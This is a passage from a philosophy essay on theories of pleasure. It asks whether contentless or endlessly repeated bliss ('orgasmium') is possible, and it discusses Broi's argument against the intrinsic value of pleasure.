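Most of these theories allow some form of isolated pleasure, including several that rule out contentless pleasure. An evaluativist who thinks bliss must represent something can still accept a mind whose only experience is that things are good. The account of moods as changes to other experiences comes closest to ruling out isolated pleasure, yet it does not require moods to have objects. So the dispute between intentionalists and their critics is not about whether a mind could contain nothing but bliss.

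The last column lists what would make an experience pleasant, but some theories also restrict how matter could come to have that experience. On Aydede's theory, for example, systems for motivation and learning would have to be working, so a block of matter in a fixed state could not have a pleasant experience, however closely it resembled one moment in a happy person's brain.

On representational theories, it is also unclear where orgasmium would get its content. Barlassina and Khan Hayward hold that whether a brain state carries the command "More of me!" depends on its biological function, and Cutter and Tye hold that a state's content depends on its normal causes. A sealed device with no evolutionary history that nothing good or bad ever affects might represent nothing, and on an intentionalist view it would then feel nothing.

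An AI might solve this problem by copying a state that evolved in animals, or by designing the device to do a job that gives its states functions, as engineers do with thermostats. Whether either would be enough depends on the theory of content. The restriction concerns how orgasmium came about and what it is connected to, so it does not make the experience any richer.

### Content without variety

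Even if pleasure needs content, the content could be very small. A device might represent only that things are good, or just wonderfulness, and repeat this every second for a billion years, as could trillions of identical devices. On an evaluativist theory, the bliss would feel just as good if the representation were false. This may disappoint people who dislike the idea of orgasmium and hope that pleasure needs content because a mind that represents something sounds less empty.

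People tire of repeated pleasures, but orgasmium might not. The third cup of coffee is less enjoyable than the first, perhaps because the drinker has already had two, whereas orgasmium need not keep any trace of what came before. If each moment of bliss started from exactly the same state as the last, nothing would make it fade. A mind without memory also could not find the repetition boring, since it would not know that anything had happened before.

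Attitude theories don't guarantee variety either. On Heathwood's theory, one sensation and a desire for it would be enough for pleasure. Helm's theory requires far more, because each pleasure must fit into a pattern of other concerns. An AI that accepted his theory could not strip a mind down to its reward circuitry, but it could build one mind with a rich set of concerns, find its happiest minute and repeat that minute, as in Bostrom's scenario. Requiring content can increase the resources needed to build orgasmium, and Helm's requirement would increase them greatly, but neither makes one moment different from the next.

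One objection to orgasmium is that its inhabitants would be deluded. They may be mistaken if their pleasure represents a world of nothing but identical devices as wonderful. But bliss that represented nothing could not be mistaken about anything, so the objection applies only to bliss with content.

### Whether bliss alone would be good

Even if contentless bliss is possible, it doesn't follow that anyone should want it. According to LessWrong, people disagree about whether a universe full of hedonium would be good, and some opponents use the idea to argue that they value more than happiness. Hedonists about value reply that pleasure is good in itself, so removing everything else from a mind would not make its pleasure any less good.

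That reply assumes that pleasure has *intrinsic* value. Broi (2026), in *The Subjectivity Argument against the Intrinsic Value of Pleasure*, defines this as value that a thing has because of its intrinsic nature alone. The value of a rare stamp is not intrinsic, since it depends on how few similar stamps exist, and nobody could discover this by studying the stamp's size and colour. In simplified form, the argument against pleasure's intrinsic value is:

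1. Pleasure is by nature the object of an attitude such as desire.
2. Nothing else in the nature of pleasure makes it valuable.
3. If both of these claims are true, the value of pleasure depends on the attitude of the person who has it.

It follows that the value of pleasure is subjective, and so not intrinsic. Kagan and David Sobel supported the argument with an attitude theory of pleasure. As Broi admits, this will not trouble hedonists who think pleasure is a feeling. Lin's hybrid theory doesn't support the argument either, because it requires someone to like some state of affairs, but not to like or want the pleasure itself.

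Broi therefore offers a version in which he accepts that pleasure has a distinctive feel. He assumes that this feel reduces to a physical or functional state, as many philosophers believe all feelings do, and that this state by nature motivates the person who has it. Aydede's account of what happens when someone tastes a strawberry describes a state of this kind. Broi adds that it is hard to see how pleasure could have evolved if it did nothing to guide behaviour. He also assumes that part of the motivation is towards the pleasure itself, since someone in a warm bath wants the pleasant experience to continue. This automatic pull is less sophisticated than an ordinary desire, but he counts it as an attitude in the sense the argument requires.

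If the argument works, hedonists must either give up the claim that pleasure has intrinsic value or deny that the way pleasure feels reduces to anything physical or functional. Broi suggests that the second option may be better for those who want to keep intrinsic value, though few of them would welcome it.

Evaluativists would question whether pleasure directs people towards itself, since they think it directs them towards other things that seem good. Broi sets their view aside because it conflicts with ordinary intuitions, pointing out that people take painkillers to get rid of the pain. The argument's second premise has a more serious gap. Broi allows that a motivating state may have other features too, and that the feel of pleasure may only partly reflect its motivational role. A hedonist could then accept that pleasure always attracts people and say that some other part of how it feels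 makes it good. To rule this out, Broi would have to show that the felt goodness of pleasure consists entirely in its attraction.

If the argument succeeds anyway and feelings reduce to physical or functional states, bliss without any motivation would not be bliss. Orgasmium would then need some tendency to prolong or seek what it felt, and it could have one. The value of its pleasure would depend on an attitude, but that attitude could be in the same small mind as the pleasure. Subjective value is also still value. Broi gives the example of friends, who are valuable to someone partly because of that person's trust and other attitudes, and are no less valuable for that.

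A hedonist who rejects the reduction can say that bliss is good purely because of how it feels, whether or not anything wants it. But then the physical facts about a device no longer guarantee that it feels anything. Broi notes that certain brain states might still tend to accompany pleasure in typical human beings. The devices Bostrom describes would be nothing like typical human beings, since they have no memory or perception and use stored answers in place of some computations. So pure bliss would most clearly be good on this view, but it would also be hardest to know whether anyone had produced it.
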